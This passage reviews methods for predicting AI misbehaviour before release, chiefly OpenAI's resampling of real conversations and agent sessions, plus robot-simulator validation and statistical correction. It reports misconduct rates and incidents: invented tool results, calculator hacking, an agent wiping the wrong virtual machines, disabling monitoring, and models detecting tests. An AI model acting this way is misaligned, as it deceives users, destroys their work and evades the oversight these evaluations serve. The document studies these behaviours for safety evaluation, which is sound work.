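Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, about 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4. They used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and left out business customers and anything with an attached file. They tracked 20 kinds of misconduct, of which 11 were harmful content, such as hate and help with violent crime, and most of the other nine were forms of deception.

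### How good the forecasts were

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) mostly measures error as a ratio, dividing the larger of the forecast and actual rates by the smaller. The median error is 1.5 times. If a behaviour actually occurs in 10 of every 100,000 responses, an error of this size would mean a forecast of 15 or about 7.

Most rates don't change much from one model to the next, so a forecast can be this accurate without a simulation. If an evaluator assumed that GPT-5.4 would behave exactly like GPT-5.2, the previous model in the comparison, the median error on the published rates for GPT-5.4 would also be a factor of about 1.5. The correlation between forecast and actual rates has the same problem. It was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across three releases. For GPT-5.4 alone, it works out at about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for copying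 the old rates. Some behaviours are a hundred times as common as others, so almost any sensible forecast will correlate well with the results.

In the formal comparison, Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by how surprising the later counts would have been if it were correct. The simulation did better than the old rates for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was no better. A few examples show why, in cases per 100,000 responses:

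| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 13 | 11 | 32 |
| Stating facts that its reasoning treats as untrue | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

In the first row, false claims about tools more than tripled, and the simulation predicted the new rate almost exactly. But it also predicted that made-up facts would fall by half when they rose, and this one error cancelled out the gain from the first row.

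The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched the web. The forecast rate was 21 times too low, while reusing GPT-5.2's rate would have given a forecast about three times too low.

The simulation predicted the direction of large changes better than Challenging Prompts, a test OpenAI already used before releases, made up of real prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. The comparison covered nine kinds of harmful content over three releases. Among the 13 cases where the actual rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation got the direction right in 12 (92%) and Challenging Prompts in seven (54%).

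Three of the six errors by Challenging Prompts concern extremism, where no model gave an unsafe answer and the test therefore predicted no change. Excluding extremism, the simulation was right in nine cases out of ten and Challenging Prompts in seven, but ten cases are too few to say how much better the simulation is. The extremism errors do illustrate an advantage of the simulation, because a very large sample of ordinary conversations can detect a change from one case in 100,000 to five that a small set of prompts can't.

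For GPT-5.4, the simulation also gave closer estimates than the old rates for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the comparison includes only behaviours for which the old rate was wrong by at least that factor, and nobody knows before release which behaviours those will be.

Williams and colleagues made the forecasts for the earlier releases in retrospect. For GPT-5.4, they registered one set of forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then improved the simulation and registered a second set on 20 April, after the release but a day before they looked at the results. They later found two mistakes in the figures for the rival methods, both of which had favoured the simulation. After they corrected these, the evidence that the simulation estimated rates better than Challenging Prompts went from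 clear (p = 0.006) to borderline (p = 0.047), and they say the corrected result shouldn't count as confirmation of their hypothesis.

### Separating simulator error from changes in the conversations

A forecast can fail because the simulator is inaccurate or because people have different conversations with the new model. Williams and colleagues separated the two by also simulating GPT-5.4 on its own later conversations. Let r(A → B) be the rate when model A responds to conversations recorded with model B, and r(A) the actual rate for model A. Then

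r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)].

The left side is the full error of the forecast. The first factor on the right uses the same model and simulator for both rates, so it measures the effect of using old conversations. The second factor uses GPT-5.4's own conversations for both rates, so any difference beyond chance comes from the simulator.

A forecast can be correct even when the old conversations and the simulator both introduce errors, because the errors can cancel. For example, if the old conversations double the estimated rate and the simulator halves it, the forecast will equal the true rate.

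The simulator caused most of the largest errors. Without its errors, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21, so for calculator hacking the simulator alone must have been off by a factor of about eight or more. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference between the software they used to run the model and the software that runs ChatGPT. They have since fixed this difference.

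This is encouraging because developers can fix software more easily than they can predict what users will do. They can also measure simulator error before a release by simulating the current model on its own conversations, but the error may be larger for a new model that uses its tools differently.

Changes in the conversations may also matter more when consecutive models differ more. All four releases came from one series within about seven months, and Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't show how well the method would work if a model's capabilities changed suddenly. They also found that rates often varied more from week to week under a single model than between successive models, although OpenAI was updating the models' instructions during this time. They now think sampling only the most recent conversations might have worked better.

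The calculator-hacking miss also shows that predicting rare behaviour requires a very accurate simulator, even when the task is one step long. The forecast was wrong by only about 0.03 percentage points. By the coupling bound, a simulator with a per-step error of 0.1% could be off by 100 cases per 100,000 after a single response, almost three times the actual rate of calculator hacking. To guarantee a forecast within a factor of two of that rate, the per-step error would have to be below about 0.018%.

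### Whether the model can tell

Williams and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to judge whether transcripts came from a test. It labeled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. For OpenAI's traditional tests, the figure was between 98.9% and 100%. Many of these tests had obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to write a file called solution.py.

The close match is less surprising than the contrast with traditional tests, because the simulated conversations were real except for the final response, and GPT-5.2 had written both the original responses and the new ones. In an actual forecast, an older model would have written the earlier responses, and the new model might notice that they don't sound like its own.

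Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) found evidence in *EvalDetectBench* that such traces persist. They had six models judge whether conversations came from tests. The same six models had produced the conversations, all of which were real, but which model wrote the responses explained 11.25% of the variation in the judgements. Each judge then replaced up to nine of the last messages with its own. The original model still explained between 8.4% and 11.3% of the variation, with no steady decline as the judges replaced more. Li and colleagues recommend using records from the same family of models, as OpenAI does. Their experiment shows that replacing the end of a conversation doesn't remove these traces, but not that models behave differently because of them.

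### Simulating tools for a stronger agent

Resampling is harder when the model is an agent. A transcript contains only the results of the old agent's commands, and giving the unreleased agent access to live systems would risk causing the harm the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues studied this problem using about 120,000 recorded sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex, the company's coding agent, with GPT-5.4. They had the newer GPT-5.5 redo the final turn of each session, which is everything the agent does between the user's last message and its answer. GPT-5.4 simulated the tools, so a weaker model was simulating the environment for a stronger agent, as in the recursion problem.

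The researchers gave the simulator four aids:

- **The original trajectory.** If GPT-5.5 runs a command that GPT-5.4 had also run, the simulator can return the same result. It can also reproduce failures such as a lost connection, which are important because unexpected tool failures often lead to misconduct.
- **The matching codebase.** The simulator has a copy of the code as it stood at the time, including files that nobody had yet added to the version history. It can run any command that doesn't need a network or other outside systems, and return the actual output.
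- **A database of past tool responses.** Recorded calls from other sessions show the simulator what a given tool's output normally looks like.
- **Read-only network access.** The simulator can look up what an internal service would return, but can't change anything there.

Suppose the agent runs the test suite, checks the status of a job on a remote machine, and then cancels the job. The simulator can run the tests for real and look up the job's status. It can't actually cancel the job, so it has to generate the response, perhaps using recorded cancellations from other sessions. If the agent checks the status again, the live service will report that the job is still running, so the simulator has to keep track of the simulated cancellation and report the job as cancelled.

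To test realism, a judge based on GPT-5.4 received the start of each session with two versions of the final turn, one real and one simulated. It picked the simulated version as real 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four. Each aid helped on its own, and combining them helped more.

The simulator was GPT-5.4 throughout, so the improvement came from records and from running code, not from a more capable model. This strongly supports the moderate position on the recursion problem, although these aids work especially well for coding.

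The 49.5% win rate doesn't prove that the simulation was accurate, because a win rate doesn't limit how much the simulation could differ from reality. The judge and the simulator were both GPT-5.4, so the judge may have shared the simulator's errors. The researchers had also tuned the prompts of both over eight rounds, alternately making the simulation more convincing and the judge stricter.

The win rate is also a poor measure of how a simulator handles serious misconduct, because it averages over all sessions and such misconduct is very rare. In a similar test before GPT-5.5's release, OpenAI found seriously misaligned actions in 0.01% of resampled turns. A simulator that responded wrongly to every dangerous action and perfectly to everything else would still have a win rate of almost exactly 50%.

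The simulator is also most likely to go wrong in those cases. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the original trajectory helps less when the new agent takes a substantially different path. New misconduct often involves doing something the old agent didn't do. OpenAI describes a real incident in its safety report on GPT-5.6 Sol. A user had authorised the agent to delete three virtual machines, but it couldn't find them, so it chose three others, killed the processes running on them and forcibly removed working files. If the old agent had stopped to ask the user which machines to delete, its trajectory would contain nothing about what happens when someone wipes the wrong ones.

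Comparing misconduct rates gives better evidence than the win rate. OpenAI reports that when GPT-5.4 redid its own sessions with simulated tools, its misconduct rates were "just about, within error bars" of the real ones. But this is the easiest case for the simulator, because an agent repeating its own work will tend to run the same commands. The corresponding check for GPT-5.5 would compare the forecast with the model's behaviour in real sessions after release.

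### Forecasts for later models

OpenAI has continued to use resampling in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI resampled internal coding sessions and predicted slightly more misconduct than with GPT-5.4, nearly all of it minor. It also used ChatGPT conversations to forecast harmful content, but warned that both the traffic and its own processing change over time. By the next release, OpenAI had changed its simulation so much that it couldn't fairly compare the ChatGPT forecasts for GPT-5.5 with what happened.

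For GPT-5.6 Sol, the simulation of internal coding work predicted more actions that users would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking or disabling monitoring. OpenAI reports increases "of similar magnitude" in real use by its staff. This is the most relevant result for agents because it compares a simulation with the new model's real work. However, OpenAI doesn't give the size of either increase in the text, and some of the resampled sessions came from an earlier version of GPT-5.6 Sol, which would make them more like the sessions the simulation was meant to predict.

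The simulation did worse in a test with a stronger agent and judge. GPT-5.4 had picked the simulated version 47.5% of the time in the test before GPT-5.5's release, but the figure was 42% with GPT-5.6 Sol as both agent and judge. By the full formula, the 42% figure means the distance between real and simulated turns is at least 0.08. The stronger judge may have noticed flaws that GPT-5.4 missed, or the stronger agent may have strayed further from the records. OpenAI changed both, so the result can't distinguish between these explanations.

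The same report sensibly reduces simulator error in the ChatGPT forecasts by comparing simulations of both the old and new models, instead of comparing a simulation of the new model with real data on the old one. If the simulator halves every rate, the predicted percentage change is still correct. Using this method, OpenAI predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would falsely claim to have finished work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5. The method doesn't help if the simulator's error affects only one model. OpenAI also tested several behaviours at a lenient significance level without correcting for the number of tests, so some of the predicted changes may be due to chance.

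These forecasts also depend on recognising misconduct in the transcripts. OpenAI tested its coding-session monitor by removing one known category of misconduct at a time from the monitor's instructions. The monitor still rated 95% of the serious cases at or above the second-highest severity level seen in real use, but it rated fewer than half at the highest level, where human reviewers mainly look. Unanticipated misconduct could therefore appear in the simulation without anyone reading the transcript.

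### A version for outsiders

Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the main experiment, because the conversations are private. Williams and colleagues therefore tried the method on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public dataset from 2023 and 2024. For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when using recent private data. The WildChat estimates also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

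*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models. Sheahan and Carroll call the predictions surprisingly accurate, and it is surprising that such old conversations work at all. But the range is wide, with 95% of the predictions within a factor of 11 of the real figure. An outsider who predicted 10 cases per 100,000 could expect the real figure to be between about one and 110.

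Outsiders also usually can't see a model's private reasoning, which the graders use to recognise deception. Without it, the average error for deceptive and similar behaviours rose only slightly, from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, though the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

Errors were about 37 times as large for the six behaviours most closely connected with agents' use of tools and longer tasks as for the rest. About two-thirds of the conversations in the WildChat sample had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting, so such data provides little to start an agent on a long task.

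Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 judging whether each response was misaligned. For the 11 models that also had published Petri scores, the two rankings were almost identical, with a rank correlation of 0.97. This is odd, because Petri constructs dramatic scenarios to provoke serious misconduct, while WildChat consists of ordinary chats. Both methods may measure a general tendency that also predicts serious misconduct, or Petri's overall score may mostly reflect ordinary faults, such as giving in to users too easily. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which. In either case, a good ranking doesn't measure how often any of the models will misbehave.

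### Rare failures and longer conversations

The method can miss rare failures. OpenAI says it can't measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a sample of 200,000 messages has only a 63% chance of including a single case, and a 95% chance requires about 600,000. A failure that occurs once in ten million messages would happen about a hundred times in a product with a billion messages, but a sample of a million would have only about a 10% chance of including it.

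Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling the conversations most likely to cause trouble, then correcting for the oversampling. That would help with rare events in familiar situations, but not with failures that only a new ability makes possible.

In a retrospective test, the automated audit would have discovered calculator hacking, a new kind of misalignment, before GPT-5.1's release. Calculator hacking was the only significant new kind that the researchers know of in the ChatGPT traffic they studied, and it was fairly common, so the test provides little evidence about how many rarer kinds the audit would miss.

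For long tasks, the main limitation is that the new model writes only one response or completes one turn. The recorded conversation may be fifty messages long, but the old model helped produce it. If the new model would have made a bad decision at message 5, a test that starts at message 50 won't include that decision or its consequences. The method also can't show how users respond to the new model, or how its small errors add up over a month. Williams and colleagues found in early experiments that simulating several turns didn't meaningfully improve their estimates. This finding is plausible for rates of misconduct per chat message, but it doesn't show that one turn is enough to predict how an agent will run a project.

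Longer replays also need a simulated user, since the recorded replies may not fit what a new agent does. *Do Personalized Skills Help Coding Agents?* (2026) starts the agent from the developer's real first request and uses a language model to play the developer from there. The simulated developer has a summary of everything the real one asked for, but chooses when to mention each requirement based on what the agent has done. The summary leaves out the original agent's reasoning and choices, so the simulated developer doesn't push the new agent towards the original solution.

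*SWE-WhatIf* (2026) tests whether such a simulated user reacts properly to a different agent. It compared agents that repeated actions the real users had objected to with agents that avoided them, and its simulator distinguished the two more clearly than the alternative simulators did. This check is useful because it covers how the user adapts, which resampling one response does not. But the framework assumes that users accept whatever they don't complain about and act only through the conversation. A developer who silently repairs the agent's code would therefore count as satisfied, and the simulated version would be too easy to please.

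These replays can cover much more of a project than a single turn. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) replays two sets of real sessions, with medians of 7 and 26 user messages, and keeps the agent's files from one message to the next. But it stops each replay after 30 user messages, and a tenth of the sessions in the longer set had about 65 or more.

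## Correcting simulated results with real trials

An evaluator who can run a few real trials can use them to measure a simulator's error and correct for it. Robotics researchers have the most practice at this. They can run the same policy (the trained model that controls the robot) in simulation and on a real arm, and many of their trials take less than a minute.

### The same robot in simulation and in reality

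Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) built SIMPLER, described in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, a set of simulated test environments in which a physics program computes how objects move. They tuned the simulated arm until it followed recorded motions of the real one, put photographs of the real room behind the simulated objects, and copied real colours and textures onto the arm and the furniture. They compared simulated and real results over about 1,500 episodes of tasks such as picking up a can or opening a drawer.

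They used two measures. The Pearson correlation, r, shows how closely the policies' simulated and real success rates follow a straight line, with 1 for a perfect fit. The mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) shows how serious the simulator's ranking mistakes are. If R_i is the real success rate of policy i, then for each pair of policies

violation(i, j) = |R_i − R_j| if the simulator ranks i and j in the wrong order, and 0 otherwise.

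The MMRV averages each policy's largest violation over all policies. Suppose three policies succeed in 80%, 75% and 30% of real trials. A simulator that swaps the first two has an MMRV of (5 + 5 + 0)/3, or about 3 percentage points. One that swaps the last two has an MMRV of (0 + 45 + 45)/3, or 30 points.

For six policies on one type of robot, SIMPLER had an average correlation of 0.92 and an average MMRV of 5.6 points. Developers often use an easier check, measuring how accurately a policy reproduces recorded demonstrations one action at a time. That check had a correlation of only 0.31 and an MMRV of 37.5 points, so single-step accuracy was a poor predictor of success on the whole task.

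Neither measure shows whether the absolute success rates are accurate. A simulator that halves every policy's success rate still has a correlation of 1 and an MMRV of 0. Li and colleagues accepted this because they wanted to help developers choose between policies, but an evaluator also has to decide whether the best policy is good enough to deploy. Absolute rates can also depend on seemingly trivial details. Replacing the simulated arm's original textures with one of the corrected versions raised one policy's success rate from 0% to 29.3%.

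Many newer simulators are video models that generate what the robot's cameras would show after each action. Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, adapted Google's Veo 2 to do this for a two-armed robot. They compared eight policies on five tasks in eight-second runs, using 80 combinations of scene and instruction, and ran more than 1,600 real trials across all their experiments. The simulator ranked the policies accurately. Its success rates were lower than the real ones but rose roughly in line with them.

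Dangerous behaviour also appeared in the same simulator. The simulated robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and it closed a laptop with a pair of scissors still inside when told to close the laptop. The researchers reproduced both failures on the real robot using props. A simulator with inaccurate success rates can therefore still show that a failure is possible, although it can't show how often the failure would happen.

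In tests of other video simulators, the absolute success rates were sometimes too low and sometimes too high. Simulated rates were generally too low in *Mem-World* (2026), and also in *WEAVER, Better, Faster, Longer* (2026) before the researchers fine-tuned the simulator. Both simulators in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) made the tasks too easy.

Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *ProWorld*, found both kinds of error in one simulator. In percentage points, their results roughly followed the line

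simulated success = 0.82 × real success + 10.5.

A policy with a real success rate of 10% would appear to succeed 19% of the time, and one with a real rate of 90% would appear to succeed 84% of the time. Video models learn mostly from successful demonstrations, so they can show a missed grasp as a successful lift. Without failed attempts in the training data, the policy with a real rate of 10% would have appeared to succeed 26% of the time.

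Two more tests, *PlayWorld* (2026) and *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), also found strong correlations:

| Test | Real results used | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| *WEAVER*, after fine-tuning | 20 trials per task | 0.87 |
| *PlayWorld* | 20 trials per policy | 0.88 |
| Wang and colleagues | 3 policies on 4 tasks | 0.95 |
| *Mem-World* | success rates on 5 tasks | 0.97 |
| *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* | 6 policies, 90 sessions each | 0.98 |

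Some of these correlations are less certain than they look because they come from very few policies. With six policies, a correlation of 0.98 has a 95% interval from about 0.85 to nearly 1. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) also warns that the correlation is unstable when the policies have similar real success rates, as two successive versions of an agent often will.

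The highest correlation in the table also comes from an easier test. The simulator received the policy's whole sequence of actions, so the policy never had to react to a simulated image. If the actions came from the real sessions, as the matched design suggests, they also contain clues about what happened. For example, a robot that reaches for a cup twice probably missed it the first time.

A simulator's correlation with real results can also vary widely between studies. Ctrl-World, an earlier video simulator, had a correlation of 0.85 in *Mem-World* and 0.33 in *ProWorld*. The two studies used different tasks and policies, so a correlation measured with one set of tasks and policies may not hold for another.

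All of these tasks are short. The runs in *WEAVER* lasted up to 40 seconds. In a second set of tests by Wang and colleagues, tasks often took more than 30 seconds, and most needed over 80 rounds of action and response. Choromanski and colleagues describe consistent simulation for a minute or more as an unsolved technical problem for their system.

### Adding the average error back

If a simulator's success rates are wrong by an unknown amount, a few real trials can estimate that amount. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a general method for combining a small number of real measurements with many predictions from a model. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, applied it to robots, with simulated runs as the predictions. The simplest version works as follows:

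1. The evaluator draws scenarios at random from the conditions of interest.
2. The agent attempts N of them in the simulator only.
3. It attempts another n of them both in the simulator and in reality.
4. The evaluator adds the average difference in the paired runs to the average simulated score.

If f is a simulated score and Y a real one, the estimate is

(1/N) Σ f_j + (1/n) Σ (Y_i − f_i),

where the first sum covers the simulated-only runs and the second covers the pairs.

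Suppose an agent succeeds in 70% of 1,000 simulated runs. The evaluator also runs 50 separate pairs, and the two results differ in eight of them. In seven of these only the simulated run succeeds, and in one only the real run does. The average difference is −6/50, or −12 percentage points, with a standard deviation of about 0.4. The corrected estimate is therefore 58%, with a 95% margin of error of

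1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3/1000 + 0.4²/50) = 0.114,

or about 11 points. The 50 real runs alone would give a margin of

1.96 × √(0.58 × 0.42/50) = 0.137,

or about 14 points. An evaluator without a simulator would need about 71 real runs to get the margin down to 11 points, so the simulator saves 21 of them.

Nearly all of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 50 pairs. Even a million simulated runs would reduce the margin only from 11.4 points to 11.1. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (2026) raises this as a general objection to such methods, because the shortage of real data limits what simulated data can add, even though simulated data is easy to produce in quantity.

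The method makes no assumptions about the simulator's quality. The formula adds the average simulated score in its first part and subtracts it in its second, so any systematic error cancels out on average. But a bad simulator makes the estimate less precise. If the simulated results in the example were unrelated to the real ones, the standard deviation of the difference would be about 0.67 and the margin about 19 points. The interval would still be valid, but it would be wider than one calculated from the real trials alone.

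*PPI++* (2023) avoids this loss by weighting the simulated scores according to how well they predict the real ones. The weight is close to zero if the two are uncorrelated. With the best weight and unlimited simulated runs, the number of real runs needed falls by a fraction ρ², where ρ is the correlation between simulated and real scores in the pairs. A correlation of 0.5 therefore reduces the real runs needed by at most 25%, and a correlation of 0.9 by at most 81%.

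This ρ measures the correlation between one policy's simulated and real results across individual scenarios. The r that robotics researchers usually report instead correlates the average simulated and real success rates of several policies. A simulator could rank ten policies perfectly and still fail to predict which scenarios a given policy will fail.

Badithela and colleagues tested the method on a real robot arm that had to pick up various objects and put them on a plate or in a box. The robot got partial credit for steps such as grasping the object, so scores ran from 0 to 1. Each estimate used 60 pairs and either 700 or about 2,100 extra simulated scenarios:

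| Policy and starting positions | ρ | Average real score | Average simulated score | Variance of real scores | Variance of difference | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy trained on one object | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.104 | 0.054 | over 25% |
| General policy, four positions | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.138 | 0.090 | over 20% |
| General policy, three easier positions | −0.05 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.014 | 0.029 | none |

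The last two rows use the same policy and simulator. When the researchers left out one difficult starting position, the robot succeeded almost every time, and the simulator could not predict its few failures. The simulated average was only 5 points too low, but the simulator saved no real trials.

The agent's own randomness also limits how many real trials a simulator can replace. Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of success on every scenario, and the simulator reproduces that chance exactly. A simulated run and a real run of the same scenario will still often have different results, just as two real runs would. Badithela and colleagues reduced this noise by using the same random seed in both runs and averaging 20 simulated runs around each real starting position. For the 60% agent, averaging would reduce the noise from the simulated runs, but the averages wouldn't help predict which real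 runs succeed, because every scenario is equally hard. The evaluator would therefore need as many real trials to confirm the success rate as they would without the simulator.

### Which real trials the correction needs

The guarantee holds only if the scenarios are random draws from the conditions the evaluator cares about. Random draws are hard to get even when evaluating a robot arm. Badithela and colleagues used about 120 real objects, mostly toy kitchen items, to represent all the objects the robot might meet, and took the objects for the extra simulations from a separate digital collection. With the general policy and four positions, the average simulated score was 0.82 on digital copies of the real objects and 0.77 on the extra objects. The extra objects were apparently harder, so the corrected estimate would be about 0.05 too low for the original set.

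For an agent that runs a firm for a year, 50 pairs of simulated and real trials would require 50 real firms, each run by the new agent for the full year. Even Project Vend ran each version of its shop only once. Month-long pairs can correct estimates only for the first month. Real results from an older agent can correct the simulator's estimates only for that agent, because the simulator's error depends on the agent.

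The evaluator therefore lacks the real trials that the correction needs. With 50 real firm-years, the real results alone would give a margin of 14 points or less, and the simulator would only narrow it. The method is much more practical for tasks that take a few hours, where 50 real runs may be affordable and simulation can reduce the cost.

The correction covers every cause of the difference between simulated and real results. If an agent behaves better in the simulator because it suspects a test, the real runs will show the difference, even if nobody knows that evaluation awareness caused it. But the agent must have real power in those runs, which may be too dangerous to allow before release.

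Fifty pairs are also too few to measure rare failures. If the simulated and real runs agree in all 50, the true rate of disagreement could still be as high as 6%. An agent that empties a customer's account in one real run out of 1,000 would probably do nothing wrong in the paired runs, so the correction would be zero. Forecasts based on deployment records can cover much rarer behaviour, but only for a single response or turn.

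### Extrapolating from short tasks

One shortcut is to measure the simulator's error against real trials on short tasks, where such trials are cheap, and extrapolate it to longer tasks. The simplest extrapolation assumes that the simulator is equally likely to go wrong at every step.

Suppose an evaluator runs 50 pairs of 10-step tasks, and the simulator goes wrong in one of them. It stayed accurate in 98% of the pairs, so if the error rate is constant, it would stay accurate through 1,000 steps in 0.98^100, or about 13%, of runs. But one error in 50 is compatible with a true error rate from 0.05% to 10.6% per task. Even if the rate is constant, the share of accurate runs at 1,000 steps could therefore be anywhere from almost zero to 95%, which makes the extrapolation useless here.

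More short trials can solve this part of the problem. If the simulator went wrong in 200 out of 10,000 short pairs, the same calculation would give a range of about 10% to 18% at 1,000 steps. The evaluator would then depend entirely on the assumption of a constant error rate (stationarity), which means that a simulator that has made no mistake so far is as likely to make one at step 900 as at step 9.

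There are good reasons to doubt this for a simulated firm. By step 900, the simulator has to keep track of hundreds of promises, prices and complaints, and the early ones may no longer fit in its context. The agent's actions can change too. For example, an agent can't propose buying a rival until it has saved enough money, so a one-week trial wouldn't test the simulator's response to that offer.

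*Mem-World* provides some evidence both for and against extrapolating from short tasks to longer ones. Its three longer tasks each required the robot to complete two movements in a row, while the camera on its wrist looked away from objects and later returned to them. Ctrl-World's results dropped sharply on these tasks, apparently because its memory could not keep the scene consistent. Mem-World's simulator was designed to remember the scene, and the gap between its simulated and real success rates was about the same on all five tasks. An evaluator who extrapolated from the short tasks would have been roughly right about Mem-World's simulator and wrong about Ctrl-World, and could not have known from the short tasks alone which simulator they were wrong about.

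In *GigaWorld-1*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how well seven video simulators predicted real results, using 324,000 simulated segments. Each full run joined 20 to 30 segments, which gives roughly 11,000 to 16,000 runs. The quality of a simulator's predictions depended mainly on whether it kept following the robot's actions consistently over a long run, and less on whether its images looked realistic over a short period. An evaluator who chose a simulator by how convincing its first few seconds looked could therefore pick the wrong one.

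Stationarity is most plausible when a task keeps returning to a similar state. If a vending machine's stock, cash and suppliers look much the same every Monday, a comparison over several weeks is some evidence about week 40. An evaluator can also test the assumption by using one-day and one-week trials to predict the simulator's error at one month, then running the one-month trial. A correct prediction supports extrapolating somewhat further, but this test would still miss a problem that starts in month six.

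Another option is to start short trials at different points in a long task. The evaluator could take real firms that are one month, six months and eleven months old, let the agent run each for a week, and simulate the same weeks. Comparing the results tests whether the simulator is still accurate after a long history, without requiring a year-long trial. As with resampling, the weakness is that the new agent did not create those histories.

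### Validating a simulator for a stated use

Spacecraft engineers also depend on simulations of events they can't repeat dozens of times in reality. NASA (2024) added a risk assessment requirement to its standard for models and simulations, NASA-STD-7009B, and separated the assessment of a simulation's capability from the assessment of its results. An older NASA software handbook requires project managers to use validated and accredited simulations when they qualify flight software.

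Engineers validate a simulation for a particular range of conditions and intended use, which the standard's 2016 version defines as the simulation's "expected purpose and application". For example, measurements of airflow around a wing at low speed can show that a simulation is accurate at that speed, but not that it is accurate near the speed of sound, where air behaves differently, even if the same program can produce results for both.

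The American Society of Mechanical Engineers takes a similar approach in V&V 40, its standard for computer models of medical devices. Engineers first state the question and the model's role in answering it. They then decide how much evidence they need, based on how heavily the decision relies on the model and how much harm a wrong decision could cause. A simulated firm used to choose between two prompts therefore needs much less validation than one used to decide whether an agent gets control of real bank accounts.

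For a language-model simulator, the principle would require a statement such as "With this model and prompt, the simulator estimates the monthly profit of these two agents in a small wholesale firm, for periods of up to 30 days, to within 10%." The statement would not cover how often the agents mislead customers, which is a different use of the simulator. It would also stop applying if the developer updated the simulator's language model, since a different simulated customer was enough to change an agent's score in τ-bench.

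A new agent chooses its own actions, so it may leave the range in which the simulator has been checked. Engineers simulating a wing can avoid this problem because they choose the speeds themselves. Text also has no simple scale, like speed, that shows when an agent has left the range. If the checks covered only price changes, an offer to merge with a rival is clearly outside the range, but an unusual discount may or may not be.

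The evaluator can at least look for runs in which the agent leaves the range where the simulator has been validated, and report them. Suppose an agent stays within that range in 850 of 1,000 simulated runs and succeeds in 600 of those 850. If the simulator is accurate within the range, the real success rate is between 60% and 75%, apart from sampling error, because the other 150 runs could all have failed or all have succeeded in reality. To narrow this interval, the evaluator needs real trials of what the agent did in those 150 runs.
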